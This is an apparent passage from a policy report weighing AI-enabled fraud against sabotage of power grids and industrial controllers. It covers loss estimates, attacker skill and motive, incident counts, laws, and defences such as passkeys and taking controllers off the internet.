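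Insurers have published scenarios costing between $50 billion and $1 trillion. The best known is *Business Blackout*, published in 2015 by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. In it, hackers destabilise part of the US power grid and leave 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. without electricity. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* reports that insurance claims alone could exceed $70 billion. The total cost would be $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion*. Lloyd's and Cambridge judged the scenario likely enough to be among the once-in-200-years events that insurers should prepare for.

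A once-in-200-years event has a yearly probability of 0.5%, so one that causes $243 billion in losses adds about $1.2 billion a year to the average loss. To match $49.65 billion, AI would have to raise the probability to about 21%, which is about 40 times higher. For a $1 trillion disaster with the same starting probability, AI would have to raise it to 5.5%. Both increases seem far too large to assume without strong evidence.

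Centrii, a company that assesses security risks for energy firms, more recently estimated that a coordinated attack on the batteries supporting the Texas grid could cost $12 billion to $65 billion, a range that includes the $50 billion mark. Batteries International reports that, according to Centrii, attackers would need to compromise only about 1,500 battery units, or 5.4% of the fleet, to destabilise the grid and affect up to 30 million people. Centrii sells help with this problem, so its estimate is probably too high. Even at $65 billion, AI would have to cause three such attacks every four years to match the modelled harm from everyday attacks.

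GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* gives the best sense of how much disruption these sums represent. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, estimates that a $100 billion attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a power grid has caused. The 2015 attack in Ukraine supports that comparison. It cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, more than 12,000 times as much. If costs rose in proportion to time, a $500 billion attack would leave the same 100 million people without power for five weeks.

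GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make such an attack possible. The attackers would have to damage essential equipment, or start a cascading blackout and keep it going. Either way, they would need to coordinate different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. AI agents that run whole intrusions could plausibly supply some of that coordination, but tests so far have used one simulated network at a time.

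### How far the break-even point can move

The ten percentage points are only as reliable as the modelled harm of $49.65 billion, which rises and falls in proportion to the global baseline. At the low end of the baseline's interval, $100 billion, the everyday attacks add only $9.9 billion a year. The annual chance of a $500 billion disaster would then have to rise by two percentage points to match that. If AI-assisted defences also stopped three-quarters of the added harm, the rise would be only half a point, or one extra disaster every 200 years. At the high end of the interval, with no help from defences, it would be 20 points.

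The $49.65 billion is a worldwide figure, but the Lloyd's scenario covers only part of one country. If ten regions of the world were equally exposed, raising the annual probability by one percentage point in each would add one $500 billion disaster every ten years on average.

The calculation doesn't settle the ranking. Under the central assumptions, a slight increase in the risk of a national blackout is not enough to put controllers first on expected cost. Someone who ranks them first on those grounds must believe that AI makes a very large disaster many times more likely, that everyday losses are much smaller than the model estimates, or that dollars are the wrong measure.

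### What an average leaves out

Many people think dollars are the wrong measure, mainly because attacks can cause deaths. In the Lloyd's scenario, death rates rise as health and safety systems fail. Economists can convert deaths into money. At $10 million per life, 2,000 deaths would add $20 billion to the cost of a blackout, about the same as the model's estimate of the yearly cost of AI-assisted phishing. But people who would accept any number of stolen passwords to prevent those deaths will not be persuaded by a comparison of average losses.

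A disaster can also do more harm than the same losses spread across separate incidents. If one house loses power, its owner can stay with a neighbour or buy a meal nearby, but in a regional blackout the water pumps stop, shops close and hospitals compete for generator fuel. The fifth week of a blackout would probably do more damage than the first, so the five-week estimate above may be too long. Most frauds don't spread like this, because other businesses can usually keep working after a builder pays a false invoice.

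Some of the damage may also be permanent, because businesses close and people move away while a region waits for new transformers. Fraud can do irreversible harm to an individual, such as a retired person who loses their life savings, but the surrounding community is still able to help.

Averages based on past records can also mislead because the records may not contain the events that matter most. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster. The true average loss is $20 billion a year, but there is an 82% chance that ten years of records will contain no such disaster and give an average of zero. Extreme losses may also be growing. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that the size of extreme cyber losses had quadrupled since 2017.

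### What is wrong with worst cases

Almost no evidence can count against a ranking by worst case. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic grid attack at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. If 20 years pass without an attack, both will feel vindicated, because the chance of that was 82% under the first estimate and 98% under the second. Yet the two estimates imply budgets that differ by a factor of ten.

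Worst-case figures are also easy to inflate. Lukosiute and colleagues examined three economic models that RAND published in 2018. One put the cost of cyber risk at $22.5 trillion, or about 22% of the world's yearly output, by applying the share of revenue lost in about 900 unusually serious incidents to whole industries. Another was based on the assumption that every asset was vulnerable, including cornfields. The models may be useful for exploring the limits of possible damage, but people have often quoted such totals as if they were real losses. Longterm Wiki lists a Lloyd's press release whose headline warns that a major cyber attack exposes the global economy to losses of $3.5 trillion, without giving the likelihood of such losses.

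Industrial controllers don't necessarily come first by worst case either, because the other threats also have severe worst cases. In 2022, ransomware led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency, and the International Monetary Fund has warned that attacks on financial institutions could threaten financial stability, as *Sovereign by necessity* reports. The theft from Binance in October 2026 cost about $6.3 billion without affecting any industrial equipment.

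Self-spreading malware could be worse than any of these. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studies programs like WannaCry that spread from machine to machine and destroy data. According to GovAI, the main obstacle for attackers is developing an exploit that works on widely used software, gives them extensive control and needs no mistake by the user. Mythos Preview was months ahead of the earlier trend in exploit development. Someone who ranks threats by worst case might therefore put automated exploitation above sabotage.

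Specific models like this one are a good response to the objection that worst cases can't be tested, because critics can dispute particular numbers. Halstead and Righetti divide the risk into attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage, and they surveyed security experts and skilled forecasters. Such modeling can also produce results that don't favor alarmists. GovAI's similar study of the power grid found that the $100 billion attack was a poor trigger for costly safeguards, partly because an AI system that let less skilled attackers carry one out would probably be more dangerous in other ways. GovAI suggests that $10 billion attacks, which appear much easier, may be a more useful threshold.

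### Which losses the law counts

Lawmakers in California and New York have mostly focused on the worst case. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, apply to developers of the most advanced AI models. Anterola and colleagues write that both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident.

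That condition excludes nearly all the fraud in the model. In the phishing row, AI causes 1.92 million extra thefts of $10,000 each. Together they cost $19.2 billion, but no single theft comes close to the legal threshold of $1 billion. One act of sabotage costing $1.1 billion would qualify. If lawmakers applied the threshold to the yearly total instead, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the modeled harm from public access.

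The single-incident rule has two good reasons behind it. Investigators can usually establish what happened in one large attack, but nobody can trace AI's part in two million small thefts. Police, banks and consumer laws also already deal with fraud, while few institutions are ready for a catastrophe. But a developer that follows the legal definition could reasonably decide to do nothing about the misuse that costs the most money.

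European rules may be broader. The EU AI Act's code of practice tells developers to assess the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". Lukosiute and colleagues think this could include AI that greatly increases the number of smaller attacks. They point out that even a 20% rise in worldwide cybercrime would cost $100 billion a year, which some companies treat as severe when a single event causes it.

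### Data that would narrow the gap

Tracking total losses won't show who is right. The $67.9 billion of modelled harm is about 14% of the global baseline, and the uncertainty in that baseline is many times larger than the modelled harm. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025 alone, for several reasons that nobody has separated. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI. They recommend watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware samples, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in how many people fraud operations hire.

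The model's baseline would be much stronger if each row had its own evidence. Anterola and colleagues suggest surveys of victims, insurance claims, ransom payments and records of breaches. For infrastructure, the most useful addition would be a count of near misses. If plant owners reported every intruder who reached a controller, including those who did no damage, researchers could estimate the chance that access leads to a stoppage and the chance that a stoppage becomes serious. Even a few hundred reports would be better than the present figures of 60 attempts and a 10% success rate, which have no direct evidence to support them.

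Human experts should also assess the sabotage and espionage scenarios, which only simulated experts have assessed so far. Instead of an average loss, it would help to ask them for the separate probabilities that some attack in the coming year costs more than $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, with and without AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk managers don't have to express a risk as a single value, and warns against settling too early on simplified scores. Researchers could begin checking the $1 billion forecasts within a few years, because attacks of that size happen. They could then give more weight to the experts who did well, although skill at predicting $1 billion attacks may not carry over to $100 billion ones.

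## Whether attackers lack skill or motive

Sabotage would outrank fraud by average loss only if AI made a very large disaster many times more likely. Whether that is plausible depends partly on why such disasters have been so rare. AI could raise the danger sharply if few groups now have the skill to cause one, but better tools should matter less if plenty of groups have the skill and hardly any want to use it.

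### Able and willing

A destructive attack needs a group that is both able and willing to carry it out, so the two factors multiply:

expected number of dangerous groups = capable groups × share willing

Suppose 20 groups in the world could black out a region, and one in 100 capable groups would do it. The expected number of groups both able and willing is 0.2. If AI raises the number of capable groups to 200, and the new groups are as likely to be willing as the original 20, the expected number rises to 2. The chance that at least one group is both able and willing rises from 18% to 87%.

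A general lack of motive reduces the danger but not the proportional increase. If only one group in 10,000 were willing, the expected number would still grow tenfold, from 0.002 to 0.02. The proportional increase is smaller only if the newcomers are less willing than the groups that were already capable. If one in 1,000 of the 180 newcomers is willing, they add 0.18 and the total rises only from 0.2 to 0.38. If they include many extremists and one in 20 is willing, they add 9. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on which groups AI would make capable.

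### States

States have the most capable attackers but several reasons not to use them for destruction, including fear of retaliation. A government that blacked out a foreign city could expect sanctions, an attack on its own grid or even missiles. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) cites only two cases of a government answering hackers with armed force, a US drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas in 2019, and neither target was a state. Borghard and Lonergan expect such responses to remain rare because cyber attacks do so little damage compared with ordinary weapons. A blackout lasting weeks would remove that reason for the victim to hold back, so deterrence is probably strongest against the attacks at the top of the worst-case ranking.

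Staying anonymous could help a state escape retaliation if it only wants to cause damage. It doesn't work for coercion, where one state hurts or threatens another to win concessions, because the victim can't give in to a demand without knowing who is making it. It is also hard to prove that a threat is real without weakening it. If a state demonstrates that it has access to a power company's systems, the company learns where to look for the intruder. Scholars who doubt that hacking can coerce anyone add that its effects are unpredictable and rarely harmful enough, according to a summary in War on the Rocks.

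Hidden access is also worth more to a state if it isn't used. Borghard and Lonergan say that cyber operations have a "use it and lose it" quality, since an attack shows defenders which flaws to fix and which tools to look for. An attack can also end years of useful spying on the same network. They quote General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, saying in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months. They acknowledge that a state that expects to lose its access soon may instead decide to use it while it can.

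In peacetime, most states seem to hold off on attacking, as Volt Typhoon did. Dragos (2026) reports that a group overlapping with Volt Typhoon got into the networks of US pipeline operators and studied what conditions would shut down an industrial process, but it does not report that the group caused a shutdown. If the group now knows how to cause one, it is holding back for lack of motive.

AI could weaken this restraint, because a state that can have a new tool written in a few hours loses less by using the old one. It would still lose its access to the targeted plant, which may be harder to replace than the tool.

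### Criminals

Most criminals want to be paid and left alone. In May 2021, a ransomware gang called DarkSide broke into the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution, and petrol stations across the Southeast ran dry. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

Stopping the fuel turned out badly for the criminals. DarkSide quickly announced that it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society, and it promised to check its partners' targets in future. Within about a week it said that it had lost control of its servers and was closing. US investigators recovered $2.3 million of the ransom, and the government later offered up to $10 million for information about the gang's leaders. Large Russian-language crime forums banned ransomware advertisements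 because the subject was attracting too much attention.

Gangs didn't stay away from industry for long. Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups attacking industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 in 2024. They hit about 3,300 organisations, more than two-thirds of them manufacturers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Significant Rise in Ransomware Attacks Targeting Industrial Operations* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 1,693, so the number of victims nearly doubled. Dragos's own announcement reports a 64% rise in attacks, which must be a count of something else.

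A stopped factory puts pressure on its owner to pay a ransom. In 2025, an attack that appears to have been ransomware closed Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for over a month. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) puts the cost to the British economy at $2.5 billion. So criminals will accept a good deal of disruption, but they seem to avoid the kind that makes a powerful government hunt them down. A shortage of petrol is more likely to provoke that response than a shortage of cars.

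Attacks like these require no knowledge of control systems, because a company may stop production when its ordering system is down or when it no longer trusts the computers next to the plant network. Gangs therefore have little use for an AI model that could teach them to burst a particular pipe, which is a good reason to expect that most newly capable criminals would not become saboteurs.

### Activists and terrorists

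Activists want publicity and usually claim their attacks, even failed ones. Ginter and colleagues describe them as amateurs without the money or organisation to build sophisticated tools, although some now have a government's approval or support. In 2025, activists opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam and stopped a small hydroelectric plant in Poland. Both times, they used equipment the owners had left open to the internet.

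Censys (2026), which scans the internet for exposed equipment, says the victims of such groups are often targets of opportunity with default or weak passwords. An activist may get all the publicity they need from a video of an open floodgate, so they have little reason to spend a year studying a harder target.

Terrorists are the clearest case of attackers who lack skill rather than motive. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, describes them as wanting disruption or destruction and sometimes having money, but as historically poor hackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI could give "rogue actors" the tools to design and carry out attacks on power grids and water systems. If one in five terrorist groups would use such tools, but only one in 1,000 criminal gangs would, then ten newly capable terrorist groups would add as much danger as 2,000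 newly capable gangs.

It is less clear that terrorists want this weapon. A group that already knows how to make bombs may find them more reliable and more frightening than a water failure, which the public could mistake for an ordinary fault.

### The cost of choosing the effect

Analysts know of only around ten families of malware built specifically to attack control systems, and Ginter and colleagues found no new ones disclosed in 2025. The small number could mean that such attacks are too difficult for almost everyone, as is often argued, that few groups have needed such malware, or that more of it is still secret. The last two explanations are plausible because Ginter and colleagues also expect states to use the cheapest tool that will do the job and keep better ones in reserve.

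Russia's attacks on Ukraine are better evidence, because nobody doubts the motive. Maschmeyer (2021) studied five of them, from 2014 to 2017, in *The Subversive Trilemma*. The attack that cut power in December 2015 took 19 months, about five to reach the control systems and another 14 to learn how to operate the equipment. The six-hour outage affected less than 1% of the population. The second grid attack took 31 months, and engineers undid its effects in 75 minutes. Maschmeyer judged that both had negligible strategic value.

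AI might shorten the time attackers spend learning. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the need for human labour has limited the number of cyber attacks in general, and that AI threatens to remove this limit. If AI had cut the 14 months of learning to two, the 2015 attack would have taken seven months, and the same team could have carried out nearly three such attacks in the time it spent on one. But three six-hour blackouts would probably not have helped Russia much more than one did.

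Maschmeyer attributes the poor returns to a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effects and the attacker's control over them. Improving one tends to make the other two worse. NotPetya, the destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017, took only six months and was the only one of the five operations with a significant strategic effect. But its makers lost control of it, and it damaged companies they had no reason to attack.

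*Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022) objected that the trilemma theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer's reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), argued that hacking becomes less effective, and so less attractive, as a state's goals become more important and urgent. If the reply is right, skill and motive are linked. States would be holding back partly because attacks work badly, and AI that made attacks quicker and more reliable would make states more willing to attack as well as more able.

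States also have other weapons. Borghard and Lonergan note that Hurricane Sandy left more than 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, some of them for weeks, and that about 50 people died from the long outages. A state at war that wants to kill people or destroy a power station can do it faster with a missile. It may therefore choose not to hack even when it has the skill and hostile intent, and AI won't change that unless hacking becomes the better weapon.

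### Easy targets that nobody attacks

Switching something off takes much less skill, and there are many targets. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts about 134,000 industrial control systems that anyone can reach over the internet. SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* reports an earlier Censys count of 145,000, including 48,000 in the United States. The SANS Internet Storm Center recorded a rise of about 30,000 such systems over the three years to 2024.

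These totals depend on what the scanners look for and how they recognise it. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) tries to explain why every count of one manufacturer's exposed controllers was different. The totals are also slow to fall, partly because about 70% of the systems Censys found are on consumer and mobile networks. The registration details often name only the telephone company, so a researcher who spots an exposed pump may have no way to warn its owner.

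Many exposed systems are probably unimportant or have a decent password, but even if only 1% were easy to disrupt, that would be 1,340 targets. The public record for 2025 contains 11 incidents in which activists caused a physical effect. Even if the real number was ten times higher, most of the people who could have carried out such an attack evidently didn't try. Motive therefore looks like the main limit on simple disruption.

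### Who causes the disruption

The most useful yearly count comes from Ginter and colleagues. They include only deliberate attacks that became public and had physical consequences, such as stopped production or damaged equipment. An attack on office computers counts if it stopped the plant. Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, gives the breakdown by type of attacker, from which the last category follows by subtraction:

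| Type of attacker | Incidents in 2024 | Incidents in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware gangs | 45 | 23 |
| States | 6 | 3 |
| Activists | 1 | 11 |
| Unknown or other | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 57 |

Ginter works for Waterfall, which sells equipment for isolating industrial networks, so a report that opens with a 25% fall in incidents is more credible than one announcing a surge. According to the same report, attacks by states and activists doubled, from 7 to 14. Peterson objects that these numbers are too small for percentages to mean much. He is right, since two years with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The jump in activist attacks alone is much harder to attribute to chance, but activists and states have become harder to tell apart, and reclassifying a few activist incidents as state attacks would shrink the jump.

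The change is clearest in ransomware. The number of industrial victims Dragos counted nearly doubled, while recorded ransomware incidents with physical effects fell by half. The 23 incidents in 2025 are equivalent to less than 1% of Dragos's 3,300 victims. Ginter and colleagues attribute the fall partly to more gangs stealing data and threatening to publish it without locking any computers. They also see some evidence that prosecutions have frightened people into quitting, and neither explanation involves a loss of skill.

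The record certainly misses some cases. According to Dragos' *Launched* (2026), companies often label an incident an office problem when it affected the computers operators used to control the plant. Every ransomware case Dragos handled in an industrial network in 2025 caused significant disruption, but companies with minor problems are less likely to call in specialists.

Ginter and colleagues give a weak argument that there can't be a huge number of hidden cases. In the industry survey they cite, only ten of the 330 respondents, or 3%, reported an outage or degraded equipment after a security incident. But if 3% of the world's industrial sites had an outage every year, the total would be far above 57. The survey can't be used to show that the hidden number is large either, because it also counted accidents by staff and its respondents may not be typical. The yearly counts are better for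 comparing types of attacker than for estimating how often plants stop.

### When war changes motives

War is the closest thing to an experiment on whether attackers lack skill or motive, because it can suddenly change people's motives while their tools and the exposed equipment stay much the same.

In *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022) collected about 358,000 reports of website defacement, in which an attacker replaces a page with their own message, from the two months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the four months after. Russian sites' share of defacements rose from 0.6% on the day before the invasion to 14.5% on the day itself, about 24 times as high. Attackers' skills can't have improved that much in a day, which suggests that their motives changed.

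But they mostly attacked random Russian and Ukrainian websites, left critical infrastructure alone, and lost interest within a few weeks. The new motive changed the targets of many easy attacks but didn't lead to difficult ones. Vu and colleagues deliberately studied low-level hackers who used simple methods, so their results are of little use for judging what states did.

Industrial incidents show a similar pattern. Ginter and colleagues link five of the 14 state and activist incidents in 2025 to the war in Ukraine, and Russia was among the three most affected countries for the first time. In the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, two groups that Dragos connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guards used data-destroying software against Israeli targets, and one of them quickly activated access it already had. If Iran was behind the 2026 attacks on American water utilities, as suspected, those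 attacks also came during a war.

Attackers with a strong motive can still fail to cause an outage, as an attack on Poland in December 2025 shows. Russian attackers who had been in the networks for months disabled control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar sites. They also hit equipment at a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, but the power and heat stayed on. Polish investigators concluded that stopping all the wind and solar sites at once would not have affected the national grid, because they generated too little electricity.

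The attackers had access and were prepared to destroy equipment, yet they didn't cause a blackout. That suggests they lacked the skill, unless Russia only meant to send a warning. Together with the earlier attacks on Ukraine, this attack suggests that lack of motive mainly limits how often people switch off exposed equipment, while lack of skill and poor returns limit large, deliberate damage. If so, AI adds most to the worst case by helping groups that already want to cause such damage. It is therefore unfortunate that Murray and colleagues' forecasts of extra attackers in their sabotage scenarios came only from simulated experts.

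### Fraud and hidden access

Many people are willing to commit fraud. Suppose 10,000 people are able to run a tailored scam and half of them are willing. If AI doubles the number who are able, and half of the new people are also willing, it adds 5,000 fraudsters. If each steals $100,000 a year, they steal another $500 million a year in total. In the earlier example, AI added 1.8 groups both able and willing to cause a blackout. To match the added fraud, those groups would have to cause an average of about $280 million of damage each per year.

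Fraud only doubles, while the number of dangerous sabotage groups grows tenfold. Fraudsters also compete for victims and for people who can launder money, so 5,000 newcomers might steal less than estimated. But the forecast for fraud is considerably more reliable than the one for sabotage, because it doesn't depend on guessing the intentions of a handful of secretive groups.

The leading states already have both the skill and the motive to maintain long-term hidden access. Borghard and Lonergan report that the overwhelming majority of state cyber operations are for intelligence or espionage. Spying rarely provokes serious retaliation, and a spy who stays hidden keeps the access. AI can add few capable groups among these states, but it can let each state watch more networks with the same staff. The newcomers would be smaller states that have always wanted to spy on their neighbours but lacked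 enough skilled people. They would probably use their new skills at once, unlike most criminals who acquire the skills for sabotage.

### What would settle the matter

A year without a disaster could mean that attackers lack skill or that they lack motive, so counting successful attacks isn't enough to tell which. Near misses would be more informative. A group that tries to damage a particular process and fails lacks skill, while a capable group that reaches the controllers and leaves them alone lacks motive, at least for now. A count of near misses would therefore be more useful if investigators also recorded each intruder's aim and the type of attacker.

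The decisive test is whether groups that already want destruction start achieving it once capable AI is freely available. That test may already have begun, since Moonshot published the files of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. If extremists without state help go from stopping exposed pumps to damaging equipment of their choice, a lack of skill was the main limit. A lack of motive was the main limit if nobody tries for many years even though open models can reliably cause such damage on realistic cyber ranges.

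The second result would take much longer to establish. If two groups in the world were able and willing to attack, and each did so once every ten years on average, there would still be a 37% chance of five years without an attack. By contrast, a few serious attempts by unsupported extremists could be strong evidence against the motive account within months, even if defenders stopped them all.

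## Whose losses count and what defenders can prevent

People who agree about attackers' skills and motives can still rank the threats differently, because they protect different things. A retired couple worries about their savings, while an energy minister worries about the grid. They also differ in which threats they can stop.

### Published rankings

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that chief executives ranked fraud and phishing as the top cyber risk to their organisations, while heads of security ranked ransomware first. The survey covered 804 people in 92 countries, including 105 chief executives and 316 heads of security, according to Computer Weekly. The Forum suggests that chief executives are trying to prevent financial losses, while heads of security are trying to keep the organisation running. Personal experience may also matter, as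 SecurityWeek's *Cyber Fraud Overtakes Ransomware as Top CEO Concern* reports that 73% had suffered online fraud in 2025 or knew a business leader who had.

Chief executives ranked ransomware first in 2025, but it wasn't in their top three in 2026. More than half of respondents still thought ransomware attacks had increased. The threat evidently didn't shrink that fast, so the change in ranking probably reflects what chief executives were hearing more than what attackers were doing.

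The answers also varied with how well prepared a company was. Chief executives of poorly prepared companies put fraud first, while those of well-prepared companies put weaknesses in AI systems first. The World Economic Forum thinks well-prepared companies are more alert to new risks. Another explanation is that they already have decent payment checks, so they would gain more from working on other threats.

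Some official rankings depend on what the agency set out to study. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), which draws on classified intelligence, NCSC expects the most significant development to be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws. But the report covers only intrusions, so it could not have ranked first a fraud that requires none, such as a false invoice from a stranger. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes fraud as the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Europol, the EU's police agency, studies criminals, so a foreign state's hidden access to a power company is largely outside its subject. The fastest-growing area also isn't necessarily the largest, and Europol calls ransomware "a dominant threat" too, with more than 120 active brands in 2025.

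Ranking threats by number of attacks gives yet another order. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), found that 51.3% of the activity it recorded in 2025 was attempts to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, many of them by activists. Yet it judged that financially motivated attacks, particularly ransomware, did the most damage in the short term. Espionage by state-linked groups made up only 5.9% of the activity, but that share is almost certainly too low, because spies hide their attacks while activists announce theirs.

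The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, doesn't rank the threats. It covers scams and cyberattacks in separate sections, and leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Its evidence stops in December 2025, and parts of it quickly became outdated. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the report's judgement that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". By autumn, GPT-6.2 Astra could do so on AISI's Zero Energy range, though the range had no defenders. The NCSC had also thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. It may still be right about well-defended targets, but planning next year's budget around either judgement would be unwise.

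None of these five publications puts industrial controllers first, which is weak evidence against doing so. The Forum asked leaders about risks to their own organisations, but most of the harm from a water failure falls on the utility's customers.

### Stopping fraud

Defenders can use passkeys to almost eliminate phishing that steals passwords through fake login pages. A passkey is a login secret that stays on a phone or computer and works only with the genuine website, so someone fooled by a fake page has nothing useful to type into it, however well AI wrote the email. In 2019, Google and two American universities measured the effect of physical security keys, an older device that works in much the same way. The keys stopped all bulk and targeted phishing attacks, while codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk attacks and 76% of targeted ones.

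CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's institutions, recommends logins of this kind, but criminals will look for ways around them. Europol says phishing is prominent now partly because the EU adopted two-step logins, which made a stolen password less useful by itself and gave criminals a reason to trick people into giving up the second step too.

A passkey doesn't protect the builder who pays the false timber invoice, because the clerk is logged in properly and wants to make the payment. The best defence against this fraud is still a call to the supplier's known number. A cloned voice doesn't defeat this check, because the clerk places the call. There seems to be no field trial of it, but it costs so little that it hardly needs one. If a firm changes 200 suppliers' bank details a year and each call takes $2.50 of a clerk's time, the calls cost $500 a year. The average business email compromise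 reported to the FBI costs about $123,000, so the calls pay for themselves if they prevent one such fraud every 246 years.

Delaying payments gives people time to change their minds and banks time to act. British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days since October 2024. In 2023, the FBI's recovery team froze 71% of the money it tried to freeze in fraudulent transfers ($538 million of $758 million), which suggests how much a pause could save. Those cases reached the team quickly, so the average victim does much worse.

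Britain has also required banks to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to refuse accounts to criminals. Reimbursement helps victims greatly, but so far the rule has done more to shift losses to banks than to prevent them. British banks reported that losses from payments that people were tricked into making fell by 2% in 2024, nearly all of it before the rule began, and then rose by 12% in the first half of 2025.

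Companies that carry fraudulent advertisements have less reason than banks to act against fraud. Europol points out that a bank can lose its licence for facilitating financial crime, while large online platforms face no comparable penalty for failing to report such advertisements. EU law does allow fines of up to 6% of a platform's worldwide turnover.

Police can sometimes remove equipment that many frauds depend on. In October 2025, they arrested a group of Latvians who rented out 40,000 telephone SIM cards in about 1,200 devices. Criminals had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. AI can write many different messages, but people still have to buy the SIM cards and install them.

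Staff training, the most familiar defence, is one of the weakest. Researchers at the University of California San Diego sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 hospital employees over eight months. Trained employees fell for them only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, and most people spent less than a minute on the training page. In the German university test described earlier, personalising emails with AI raised the click rate by about four points compared with generic emails to similar staff. The hospital and university groups aren't directly comparable, but AI could plausibly cancel the whole benefit of training.

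A Swiss team studied more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that showing a lesson to people who clicked on phishing emails didn't make them more careful, and may have made them less careful. But enough employees reported suspicious emails quickly and accurately for the company to catch new campaigns early, so an employer is probably better off adding an easy reporting button than another compulsory course.

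### Protecting controllers

Taking controllers off the internet is the simplest and most effective way to protect them. In late 2024, Censys found nearly 400 control screens for American water systems that anybody could view online, and about 40 of them could be operated without a password. It gave the list to the US Environmental Protection Agency and the software's manufacturer. Within weeks, owners had secured more than half, and by May 2025 fewer than 6% were still exposed.

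A list and some telephone calls worked so well because one manufacturer had supplied all the screens and Censys could tell which utilities owned them. Most exposed industrial systems are harder to trace to their owners, as the earlier discussion of mobile networks showed.

The advisory on Siemens controllers from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA also recommends disconnection, along with an inventory of equipment, proper passwords, separation of the plant from the office network and monitoring for unusual commands. It also suggests one-way gateways, which let production figures leave the plant but let nothing in. It doesn't estimate how much any of these measures reduces attacks. Disconnection should probably come first because defenders can do it without knowing which flaw the attacker will use next.

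Small utilities have understandable reasons for not doing this. A technician who can log in from home doesn't have to drive to a pumping station at 2 a.m. The agencies warn that a contractor may have set up the remote connection, so the owner may not know it exists. Many utilities have no security specialist, and about nine in ten American community water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer.

Regulation has been weak too. In March 2023, the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations challenged the order in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. In 2024, the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected were breaking basic legal requirements on risk and emergency planning, and that some still used default passwords.

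Monitoring suits larger utilities better. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), written for water companies after the Monterrey intrusion, advises them to prioritize early detection and response. That is sensible for a company with staff on duty all night, but a utility with one technician may not read the alert until morning, and the Monterrey attacker's model found the route to the plant within hours. Such a small utility would benefit more from WaterISAC's other advice, to fix common weaknesses.

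Manual operation limits the damage when other defenses fail. In November 2023, attackers linked to Iran disabled a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff ran the station by hand, and customers kept their water. Manual operation helps regardless of the attacker's skill, and it also helps when a faulty update causes the failure. It requires staff who know how to run the equipment by hand, so a utility that automates its stations and cuts its crew to save money loses some of this protection.

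### Removing hidden intruders

Persistent malware is probably the hardest of the three threats to prevent cheaply, because a company has to find a hidden intruder before it can remove it. The company can call a supplier or unplug a controller without knowing whether anyone is attacking it.

Defenders have good reason to start with internet-facing equipment. CERT-EU found that firewalls, remote-access systems and similar devices remained the entry points with the highest impact, and it recommends updating them first. Updating doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. In 2023, a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in Barracuda's email security devices and hid in them so thoroughly that patching wasn't considered enough. Barracuda told affected customers to replace the devices even if they had installed the patch, but few small organisations keep a spare.

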